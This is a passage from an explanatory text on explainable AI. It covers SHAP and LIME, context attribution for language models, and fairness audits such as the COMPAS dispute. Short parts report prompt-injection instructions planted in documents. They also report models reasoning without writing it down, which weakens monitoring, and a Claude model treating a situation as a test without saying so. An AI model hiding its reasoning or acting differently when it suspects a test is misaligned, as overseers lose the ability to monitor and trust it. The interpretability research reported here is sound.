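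Some of these failures are unsurprising for SHAP, because its attributions don't measure the effect of changing a feature. In a linear model, for example, marginal SHAP gives an exactly average income an attribution of zero, no matter how much a higher income would change the output.

### Randomise the model

A randomisation test replaces the numbers that a model learned in training with random ones, then generates an explanation of the scrambled model. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the model learned. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists this test among the common checks of faithfulness. It also reports that explanations of image models often resemble the output of a simple edge detector. Such an explanation can look convincing because it outlines the object, even though an edge detector doesn't use the model at all.

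The test catches explanations that ignore the model, such as one that always names the feature with the largest value. But an uninformative explanation can still pass. One that merely repeated the model's prediction would pass because it would change when someone scrambled the model.

### Plant a fault and look for it

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that could use only ten words, which the researchers knew. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues set the harder task of finding a fault that the user doesn't suspect. They trained neural networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. For the faulty networks, they added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the signal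 to new images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

The researchers tested four attribution methods that use a network's gradients, but not LIME or SHAP. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the faulty network's attribution maps highlighted it. The maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag, where 1 means identical. Maps from sound networks, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer who saw a highlighted tag could raise a false alarm. On X-rays without the tag, the maps did not reveal the fault. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

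The study also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The faulty classifier got a median rating of 4 from people who saw no explanations. Among people who saw explanations but had no warning about possible faults, the median was 3, so the explanations made them more cautious but did not make them reject it. Among people who saw explanations and had a warning, only the group shown concept-based explanations rejected it, with a median of 2. These explanations measure how much a prediction depends on an idea that someone has named in advance, such as "stripes".

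*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a different measure that can compare all types of explanation method, and argues that some methods may detect unknown faults.

The experiment suggests that an engineer who suspects hospital tags are influencing a network should explain images that contain a tag, for the class the tag might favour, then remove the tag and run the network again. People found the snow in the wolf photographs easily, partly because they could see it in the pictures. Explanations that reveal no problem are only weak evidence that a model has no hidden faults.

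### Features that only cancel noise

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the world. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model uses age to subtract the normal effect of aging from blood pressure. Age is a suppressor variable here, a feature unrelated to the outcome that helps the model cancel noise in another feature.

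Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse the problem with two features. Here is their simplest case with invented numbers. Illness raises blood pressure by 10 points relative to the average and good health lowers it by 10. Being older adds another 10, and being younger subtracts 10. The model takes the blood pressure, subtracts the effect of age, and predicts illness if the result is positive. The four types of patient are equally common:

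| Patient | Blood pressure relative to average | Effect of age | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, older | +20 | +10 | +10 |
| Ill, younger | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Healthy, older | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Healthy, younger | −20 | −10 | −10 |

The model is always right. Age alone would be useless, since half of each age group is ill. Blood pressure alone would give 75% accuracy, with guesses for the two patients who have average readings.

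For the younger patient who is ill, marginal SHAP gives 0 to her blood pressure and +10 to her age, which is unrelated to the disease, because the model is linear and both features average zero. Conditional SHAP gives each feature +5, because neither value by itself changes the expected output from zero. After seeing either explanation, a doctor who knows that age is irrelevant might reject a perfect model, and one who doesn't know this might conclude that being young is dangerous.

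The deletion test fails in the same way. Replacing age with its average leaves the model with blood pressure alone, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75% and age appears important. Wilming and colleagues derive similar results for a more general version with continuous noise. LIME, both versions of SHAP, counterfactual explanations and two deletion-style tests all give the suppressor some importance. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods also did poorly on a larger benchmark with known answers.

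Haufe and colleagues conclude that these methods can't reliably support scientific discovery or the diagnosis of faulty data. They argue that, for such purposes, a non-zero attribution should at least guarantee that the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. Readable models have the same weakness. The blood-pressure model's weight of −1 for age is visible to anybody, but it can still be misread.

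As with the breakfast in the diabetes example, crediting age is right for a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, but wrong for someone asking whether older people get higher scores. The average output is zero in both age groups.

A simple extra check separates these questions by calculating the covariance between each feature and the model's output. Since everything here averages zero, the covariance is the feature's value times the output, averaged over the four patients. It is 100 for blood pressure and 0 for age. Haufe's earlier method, Pattern, is based on this calculation. But checking features one at a time can also miss those that matter only in combination. Suppose two gene variants are independent, half of people carry each one, and a disease affects people with exactly one of them. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, although together they determine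 who has it. Martin and Haufe's causal version of SHAP is another response to suppressors.

### The same attribution for opposite models

The sickness score example showed that SHAP can give the same attributions to models that respond in opposite ways when a symptom disappears. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a general problem for attributions that, like SHAP's, are both complete and linear. Complete attributions have local accuracy, meaning they add up to the prediction minus the average output. Linear attributions treat each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of its features.

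To see how the proof works, take a model that uses only income. SHAP then gives income the prediction minus the average output. Suppose the background data contain five applicants, one at each income below:

| Income | £10,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, chance of approval | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model B, chance of approval | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

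Models A and B both give a score of 0.6 to an applicant who earns £30,000. Both have an average prediction of 0.4, so SHAP gives her income +0.2 in each. A raise of £10,000 would help her under model A and hurt her under model B. This is possible because a flexible model's predictions can vary in any way near her income, as long as its predictions elsewhere keep the average the same.

The theorem therefore needs a flexible class of models and background data that include some cases away from the applicant. Neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't. Under these conditions, consider any rule that uses a complete and linear attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near a case. Its guaranteed performance satisfies

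specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting its absence, each measured on the model for which it is lowest. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and the rule can't guarantee anything better.

The researchers also ran experiments to test whether ordinary models behave as badly as the worst-case theorem allows. They trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tried to infer from attributions whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients, which rely on the model's behavior closer to the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

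Querying the model directly works better. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature. According to the researchers' formula, *n* random queries will detect such an effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five queries give 92%. The number of queries needed grows quickly if the features may have to change together. The researchers estimate that ten features would need about 20,000 queries to reach 90%.

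### What an explanation rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, by Günther, Szabados and colleagues, appeared in 2025. Its November 2026 revision addresses the broader question of whether an explanation gives any information about how the model treats other cases.

Suppose a loan applicant knows only that the lender's model is a decision tree. When she learns her own prediction, she can rule out every tree that would have given her a different one. When she receives an explanation, she can also rule out every tree that would have produced a different explanation. She then picks some other applicants at random and lists all the combinations of outputs that the remaining trees could give them. The explanation is informative if, with some positive probability, this list is shorter than it would have been if she had known only her prediction.

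An explanation has to do more than rule out a few models. A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero for an applicant rules out trees that split exactly at the applicant's values, but the remaining trees can still give any finite group of other people the same outputs as the excluded trees.

Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP is uninformative when a decision tree can have any depth. SHAP runs the model on mixtures of the applicant's values and other people's, so her SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with her. If the features are continuous, a random stranger almost never has exactly her income or age. A tree of any depth can therefore put each stranger in a tiny leaf and give him any output without changing her SHAP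 values.

A tree of depth *K* has at most 2^*K* leaves (eight for a depth of three), so it can't keep doing this as the group of strangers grows. Matching all the outputs for a large enough group can use up every leaf, leaving no freedom to produce the required SHAP values. The explanation then rules out some trees, so SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth.

The result assumes exact SHAP values and continuous features whose combinations can all occur. It doesn't apply directly to the sickness score, which has only four possible patients. More explanations don't help if the trees are unrestricted, because the same argument works for any finite number of explanations. The result holds even for additive models if their curves can jump freely. SHAP recovers each curve's contribution for the applicant exactly, but that contribution could be different if the amount changed by a penny.

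Anchors and counterfactuals have similar limits. An anchor with 100% precision is informative because it guarantees the decision throughout a region, but one with 95% precision is not informative for unrestricted trees. A counterfactual is informative if it is certain to be the closest case with a different decision, because every closer case must then get the original decision. Practical search methods usually can't guarantee that they have found the closest case.

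### How much the theorems matter in practice

Real models may be much simpler than the ones in these proofs. Training doesn't normally give every other person a separate leaf, and Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the simplicity of models for tabular data may explain why local methods have sometimes worked well on such data. But an applicant can rely on a model's simplicity only if she knows about it. The limit on depth also has to be low to be useful. A boosted model with 200 trees of six levels each is equivalent to a single tree with up to 1,200 levels. SHAP is informative for trees of that depth, but the proof requires around 2¹²⁰⁰ other cases, more than any lender will ever have.

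A lender can deal with this by adding a statement of stability to its explanation, such as "If your income were up to £2,000 higher or lower and nothing else changed, our decision would be the same." This rules out every model that changes its decision within that range. The lender has to verify the statement. For a decision tree, it can do this exactly by checking the relevant splits. Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the paper's authors, is due to give a talk in December. Its abstract, published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026), similarly proposes adding "concrete, valid interpretations" to explanations.

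Developers need less certainty when exploring or debugging a model because they can test a suspicion, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they removed misleading words from the newsgroup data and retrained the classifier. A wrong suspicion would have wasted only a little of their time. An applicant who receives a refusal letter usually can't run such an experiment, so the lender should run it before sending the letter.

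## Explaining the output of a language model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that repaying her loan early costs £50. The figure may come from a web page that the bank's software added to her question, or from the model's training. Researchers have adapted LIME and SHAP to identify the source.

The features are now pieces of the prompt, such as words, sentences or whole documents, and the analyst has to choose their size. The output is a sequence of tokens, so it also has to be turned into a number. The usual way is to keep the original answer fixed and measure its probability as the prompt changes. That probability is the product of each answer token's probability given the prompt and the answer tokens before it.

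Another way is to have the model answer each altered prompt and measure how much the meaning of the answer changes. In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani (2025) measures this change with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, and then fits a weighted linear surrogate as LIME does. This suits models that provide only their output text. But the explanation depends on the measure of meaning, which might treat "£50" and "£500" as nearly the same answer.

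### ContextCite step by step

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the parts of the supplied text that led a model to make a particular statement. This differs from finding a citation, which is meant to support the statement. If the chatbot had misread a sentence about a £50 account fee, no page would support its answer, but the method should still point to the misread sentence. It has five steps:

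1. Split the supplied text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make altered versions of the text, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, calculate the probability *p* of the original statement, given the question, the remaining sources and whatever the answer had already said.
4. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limit.
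5. Fit a linear surrogate to the log-odds with the lasso and report its coefficients as the sources' scores.

This is LIME with the same weight for every altered version, as both Cohen-Wang and colleagues and *TracLLM* (2025) point out.

In one example, 32 altered versions of a 98-sentence text were enough to explain a statement. A statement usually depends on only a few sources, and when it does, the number of versions needed grows with the number of relevant sources but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. An explanation still takes about 32 times as much computation as the answer. The model can process the versions in parallel, and the same runs can explain any other sentence of the answer.

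### Three passages about a fee

Suppose the chatbot received three passages. One gives the £50 fee, one explains which loans the fee applies to, and the third lists the bank's opening hours. With only three passages, we can use all eight versions. The table gives invented log-odds for the answer "£50", with probabilities in brackets. The last column gives the values if the third passage repeats the fee instead of listing the opening hours.

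| Passages kept | Third gives opening hours | Third repeats the fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 (5%) | −3 (5%) |
| Fee | +2 (88%) | +2 (88%) |
| Loans | −2 (12%) | −2 (12%) |
| Third | −3 (5%) | +2 (88%) |
| Fee and loans | +3 (95%) | +3 (95%) |
| Fee and third | +2 (88%) | +2 (88%) |
| Loans and third | −2 (12%) | +3 (95%) |
| All | +3 (95%) | +3 (95%) |

If we ignore the lasso's slight pull towards zero, each passage's score is the average log-odds with the passage minus the average without it. In the first case, the passage about fees gets 2.5 − (−2.5) = 5, the one about loans gets 1, and the one about opening hours gets 0. These scores reproduce all eight rows exactly.

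If the third passage repeats the fee, the two fee passages get 2.5 each. Removing only the first one leaves the log-odds at +3 instead of lowering them by 2.5, because the other supplies the same figure. Leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing each passage by itself, are also misleading, because they give both fee passages zero even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

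### How well it works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and on questions about documents. With 32 altered versions, it matched or beat the alternatives at finding sources whose removal made the statement less probable. One alternative, based on the model's attention weights (which control how much each token draws on earlier ones), came close for one model but did badly for another. When attackers had planted hidden instructions in documents, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, although two of the four sets of attacks had only about 20 examples each.

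Several methods try to reduce how often the model must be run. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each new version of the prompt based on the results so far, which saved up to 30% of the runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs guarantee good approximations of all leave-one-out scores at once, assuming the model meets a defined stability condition. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) has a smaller open model score a commercial model's answer, which avoids repeated calls to the commercial model. The resulting explanation describes the smaller model, so it is only useful if both models depend on the same parts of the prompt.

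### Shapley values for words

SHAP needs a value function that always gives the same result for the same features. Language models often choose tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and two words that contribute equally may get different attributions. *llmSHAP* (2025) stores the output for each combination of features and reuses it. This restores the Shapley properties for the stored outputs, but those outputs may not be typical of the model.

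*TokenShapley* (2025) scores every token of the supplied text without sampling combinations of tokens. It stores each token with the text before it, finds the stored entries most similar to the current point in the answer, and calculates exact Shapley values for this nearest-neighbour search. The calculation is fast, but it explains the search and not the language model.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared ContextCite and TokenShapley on three language models and three datasets. They removed random sets of sources and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. The correlation was 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite and 0.11 to 0.56 for TokenShapley. The test favours ContextCite because ContextCite fits its surrogate model to the same kind of removals.

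### Searching for combinations

Methods that score each word separately do badly when meaning depends on a combination of words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", they give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although each word is negative by itself. Checking every combination in a long text is impractical, since even 100 words form about 75 million groups of five.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few combinations matter. They choose which inputs to hide using an error-correcting code, the kind of code that recovers messages from noisy signals, so that the pattern of changes in the output identifies the important combinations. The table shows R² for predicting the model's output when random inputs are hidden:

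| Task | Inputs | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Questions across several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| Questions across several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

A negative R² means that the surrogate does worse than always guessing the average. SHAP's scores are so low partly because the test hides about half the inputs, while KernelSHAP gives most weight to versions of the prompt that keep nearly all or nearly none of them. The low scores are a good reason not to use SHAP to predict what happens when half a prompt is removed, but they don't show that SHAP divides credit incorrectly among the inputs.

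SPEX needed between 16,000 and 43,000 runs for each explanation in these tests. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) achieved the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many. They noticed that when three words matter together, pairs of those words usually matter too. Boosted trees learn such patterns easily, so the researchers fit trees to the language model's outputs and read the important combinations off the trees. The resulting explanations were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than those from a lasso that scores each input separately.

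ProxySPEX finds its combinations in the trees, which may differ from the language model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this difference, much as Tree MSR does for single features. The corrected method had lower error than ProxySPEX and an older regression method across 54 datasets, including some language tasks. But Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, so an explanation of a long document will usually still describe the trees rather than the language model.

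### What removing text can't reveal

Real tests also include redundant passages, like the repeated fee passage. Trinh and colleagues gave models six passages with each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Supplying only the passage that ContextCite ranked first gave the largest model 57% of the accuracy gain it got from all six. Removing that passage from the six lost only 7% of the gain, because the others could largely replace it.

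The same study tested models that had already been trained on some of the passages. The researchers trained each model further on a collection of documents, then drew three of the six passages from that collection and three from documents the model had not been trained on. They used the scores from four attribution methods to guess which passages were in the training data. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The further training also changed the scores. Rankings from before and after it overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

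The four methods were not designed for this task, and the researchers had to invent the rule that turned scores into guesses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues would also call a passage's low score correct if the model could give the same answer without it. Trinh and colleagues object that a passage can support an answer and still score near zero, so a system that discards low-scoring passages may lose the evidence someone needs to check the answer. The bank can partly resolve this by asking the question without any passages. If the chatbot still answers "£50", the passages weren't necessary, but they may still have influenced the answer when they were included.

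Attribution can also miss a source that affected the answer through an earlier step. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite removes the sources but leaves the first sentence in place, and the second sentence follows from it. The passage with the birth date may therefore get no credit for the age. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a statement back through earlier turns of a conversation one step at a time. Adding this tracing to ContextCite improved every measure for all four models tested.

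Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the remaining sentences. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a text mentions John, then Charlie, and then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

### The model's own reasons

Unlike a credit model, a language model can be asked for its reasons. MYCIN printed its actual rules, but a language model produces its reasons in the same way as any other text. Kang and colleagues note that these reasons can therefore have the same faults as its answers. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer because it becomes part of the input, but an explanation written afterwards comes too late to do so.

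One way to check a model's stated reason for an answer is to remove the fact it cites and run the model again. Kang and colleagues gave a small Llama model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track and pulling the lever might strain the reader's muscles. Asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true, the model answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. Removing the final sentence, which said that the reader hadn't stretched yet, raised this to 20.8%, even though the sentence was a further reason not to pull the lever. If the model had cited the risk of strain to explain a correct answer, the explanation would have sounded sensible but hidden the fact that the sentence made correct answers less likely.

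Recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning can still be informative, but a reader can't assume that a short, tidy chain of steps is complete.

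### Reading internal activity

Butler and colleagues see input attribution as a first step towards studying a model's internals. It identifies which combinations of inputs matter, and researchers can then ask how the model computes its answer from them. The same algorithms can also help answer that question. Butler and colleagues treated a Llama model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, as features and switched them off in different combinations. They could remove more heads by taking interactions into account than by using the lasso.

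Other tools are meant to show what the model represents while it works. The Jacobian lens shows which concepts are present at the model's intermediate layers. If a model has to multiply 3 by 4 and then add 5, such a tool would ideally show the 12 even if the model writes only 17. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that finds such intermediate results more reliably, though they present their findings as preliminary.

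*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for turning a language model's internal activity into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation, a long list of numbers from inside the original model. A second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The reward doesn't require the description to be true, so the copies could in principle pass information in wording that misleads a human reader. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training. In checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. Independent methods, such as changing the prompt, confirmed the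 findings.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team was concentrating on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. According to Lindsey, turning internal activity into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

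They also require access to the model's activations, which a bank that rents a commercial model normally doesn't have. To find out where the £50 came from, the bank can remove the fee passages one at a time and then together. It can also change the fee in every passage to £70 and see whether the chatbot's answer changes to match.

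## Using explanations to look for discrimination

Discrimination by a lender often shows only across many applicants, so an audit starts by counting the lender's decisions for each group. If there is a gap between groups, explanations can suggest which features cause it.

### Three ways to measure fairness

Suppose a model gives every applicant either an 80% or a 20% chance of repaying a loan and recommends approving those with 80%. The lender tests the model on 100 applicants from each of two ethnic groups. It lends to all of them, because a lender normally never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

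| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model says approve, applicant repays | 40 | 16 |
| Model says approve, applicant defaults | 10 | 4 |
| Model says refuse, applicant repays | 10 | 16 |
| Model says refuse, applicant defaults | 40 | 64 |

The three most common measures of fairness use these counts in different ways:

| Measure | What must be equal in both groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
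| Equal selection rates | P(approve) | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Equal error rates | P(refuse, given that the applicant repays) | 10/50 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |
| | P(approve, given that the applicant defaults) | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 = 6% |
| Calibration | P(repay, given a score of 80%) | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| | P(repay, given a score of 20%) | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, so a given score means the same thing for applicants in either group. But it would reject half of the reliable applicants in group B and only a fifth of those in group A.

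Better engineering can't fully remove this conflict. The groups have different base rates, since 50% of group A repay but only 32% of group B do. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that calibrated scores can have balanced errors only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts every case perfectly. The paper measures balance by average scores, and here people who repay have an average score of 68% in group A and 50% in group B. Calibration and balance conflict even when they only have to hold approximately, unless the data come close to one of the two exceptions. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

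### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict was at the centre of a public argument about COMPAS, the risk score used in US courts. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. The journalists counted medium and high scores as "higher risk". Their counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

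| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, pointed to the last row, where the two groups have similar figures. ProPublica answered that the score might be useful to judges and still look very different to a defendant wrongly labelled a future criminal.

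Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the rows depend on each other. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the share of higher-risk defendants who have a new arrest, FPR the false positive rate (third row) and FNR the false negative rate (fourth row). Then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal. For example, suppose COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37% for both groups, its figures for all defendants together. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones, so much of the difference that ProPublica found would remain.

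The difference can still do harm, despite the formula. Chouldechova also worked out its effect under a simple policy that gives higher-risk defendants a longer penalty. If the label added 12 months, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve on average 12 × (0.45 − 0.23) ≈ 2.6 months more than white defendants. If the label instead brought help with finding work or housing, the same difference would favour Black defendants. The right measure therefore depends partly on what the institution does with the score. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

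All these figures depend on the quality of the records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists built their dataset. The mistake raised the overall share of people with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%, which also affected the PPV, but it had little effect on the disputed error rates. A deeper problem is that the records count arrests, not crimes. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warns that police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood will record more crime there, even if its crime level is average. Error rates and calibration can therefore look fair when the auditor checks them against biased records.

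### Why the attribution for ethnicity doesn't settle the question

A model's attribution for ethnicity can be zero even when its approval rates differ widely between ethnic groups, so checking the attribution is no substitute for counting approvals in each group. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone in the north of a city and refuses everyone in the south. In group A, 80% of people live in the north, compared with 20% in group B. The model doesn't use ethnicity, so marginal SHAP gives ethnicity zero for every applicant. Yet the lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Postcode is a proxy here, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute.

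Conditional SHAP would give ethnicity a nonzero attribution in this case, because knowing an applicant's ethnicity helps to predict her postcode. But it can also miss a difference between groups, as in this example adapted from *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. A model's scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2, all equally common. Everyone with −1 or 1 belongs to group A, and everyone with −2 or 2 belongs to group B. Both groups average zero, so learning someone's group never changes the expected score, and conditional SHAP gives the group an attribution of zero. If the lender approves scores above 1.5, it approves half of group B and nobody in group A.

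Deleting the proxies is hard. In all four datasets they studied for *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) could guess people's sex or race from the other features better than chance. In data on law students, they kept only the features with no measurable link to race, and every model trained on those features predicted the same result for all students.

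A non-zero attribution doesn't prove unfairness either. ProPublica found that 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. The same rating therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. If a score used sex to correct this, sex would have a non-zero attribution and the score would be more accurate for women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. The law may forbid such a correction, but that objection is separate from the claim that the score harms women.

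Even a faithful explanation may not show where discrimination came from. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications based on its earlier admissions. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so. An explanation could have shown which parts of an application the program rewarded, but not why the selectors had favoured those parts. Researchers have also built discriminatory models whose bias LIME and SHAP failed to show.

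### Dividing a gap among the features

SHAP can help more if the auditor uses it to explain the gap between two groups. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, describe a method that Scott Lundberg proposed in 2020. The auditor calculates SHAP values for everyone, averages each feature's attribution within each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Because each person's attributions add up to their prediction minus the same base value, the differences add up to the gap:

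average score in A − average score in B = Σ (average attribution of feature *i* in A − average attribution of feature *i* in B)

In the lending test above, the average score was 50% in group A and 32% in group B, a gap of 18 percentage points. The base value is the overall average, 41%. With invented attributions, the result might be:

| Feature | Average in group A | Average in group B | Share of the gap |
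|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | +6 | −6 | 12 |
| Income | +4 | −4 | 8 |
| Missed payments | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Total | +9 | −9 | 18 |

Postcode accounts for two-thirds of the gap, so the auditor should look at it first. Dropping postcode wouldn't necessarily shrink the gap by 12 points, since a retrained model might rely more on another proxy. The table also doesn't show whether it is fair to count income.

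The method compares only averages, which can hide a difference in decisions. In the example with scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, both groups have the same average score, so there is no difference for the method to explain, even though the lender approves no one in group A.

### Guessing someone's group from their explanations

Mougan and colleagues developed a test that considers all the attributions together. If a model treats two groups alike, they argue, nobody should be able to tell from an explanation which group the person belongs to. The test has five steps:

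1. Split the data into three parts and train the model on one of them, unless it already exists.
2. Calculate SHAP values for the people in another part, leaving out the protected attribute.
3. Train a second model, the inspector, to guess each person's group from these values.
4. Measure the inspector's AUC on the remaining part. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a statistical test can show whether a higher figure could be luck.
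5. If the inspector succeeds, read its coefficients to see which features' attributions gave the group away.

If a model passes this test exactly, both groups have the same distribution of scores, because the attributions determine the score. But a model can give both groups the same distribution of scores and still fail the test. Suppose a hiring model adds points for exams and subtracts points for experience for most applicants in one group, and does the reverse in the other group. The total scores may match even though the explanations differ.

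The researchers tried this on US census data from California, with XGBoost models and logistic regression as the inspector. They compared it with an inspector that saw only the models' predictions. The groups are the racial categories in the data:

| Model predicts | Groups | AUC from predictions | AUC from attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Income | Black and Mixed | 0.52 | 0.60 |
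| Employment | Other and Black | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Same address a year earlier | Asian and Mixed | 0.51 | 0.75 |

In the last four rows, the predictions contain almost no information about a person's group, but the attributions contain a good deal. When the researchers assigned people to groups at random in the income data, the AUC from attributions was 0.50, as it should be. In the same data, education stood out as a proxy for race, while weekly working hours mattered less.

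The test also distinguishes a biased model from biased data. In a simulation, one feature was linked to the protected group but irrelevant to the outcome, so it was not useful for prediction. An inspector using the raw features wrongly indicated bias in the model, while one using the attributions stayed close to 0.5. LIME gave similar results to SHAP in the simulations.

Whether a high AUC shows unequal treatment is debatable. The hiring model above could apply the same formula to everyone, and the explanations would still differ if one group tended to have better exam results and the other more experience. Many people would call that equal treatment. Mougan and colleagues leave the choice between philosophical views of fairness to public debate. For an auditor, a high AUC is best treated as a reason to look at particular features and ask whether their use is justified.

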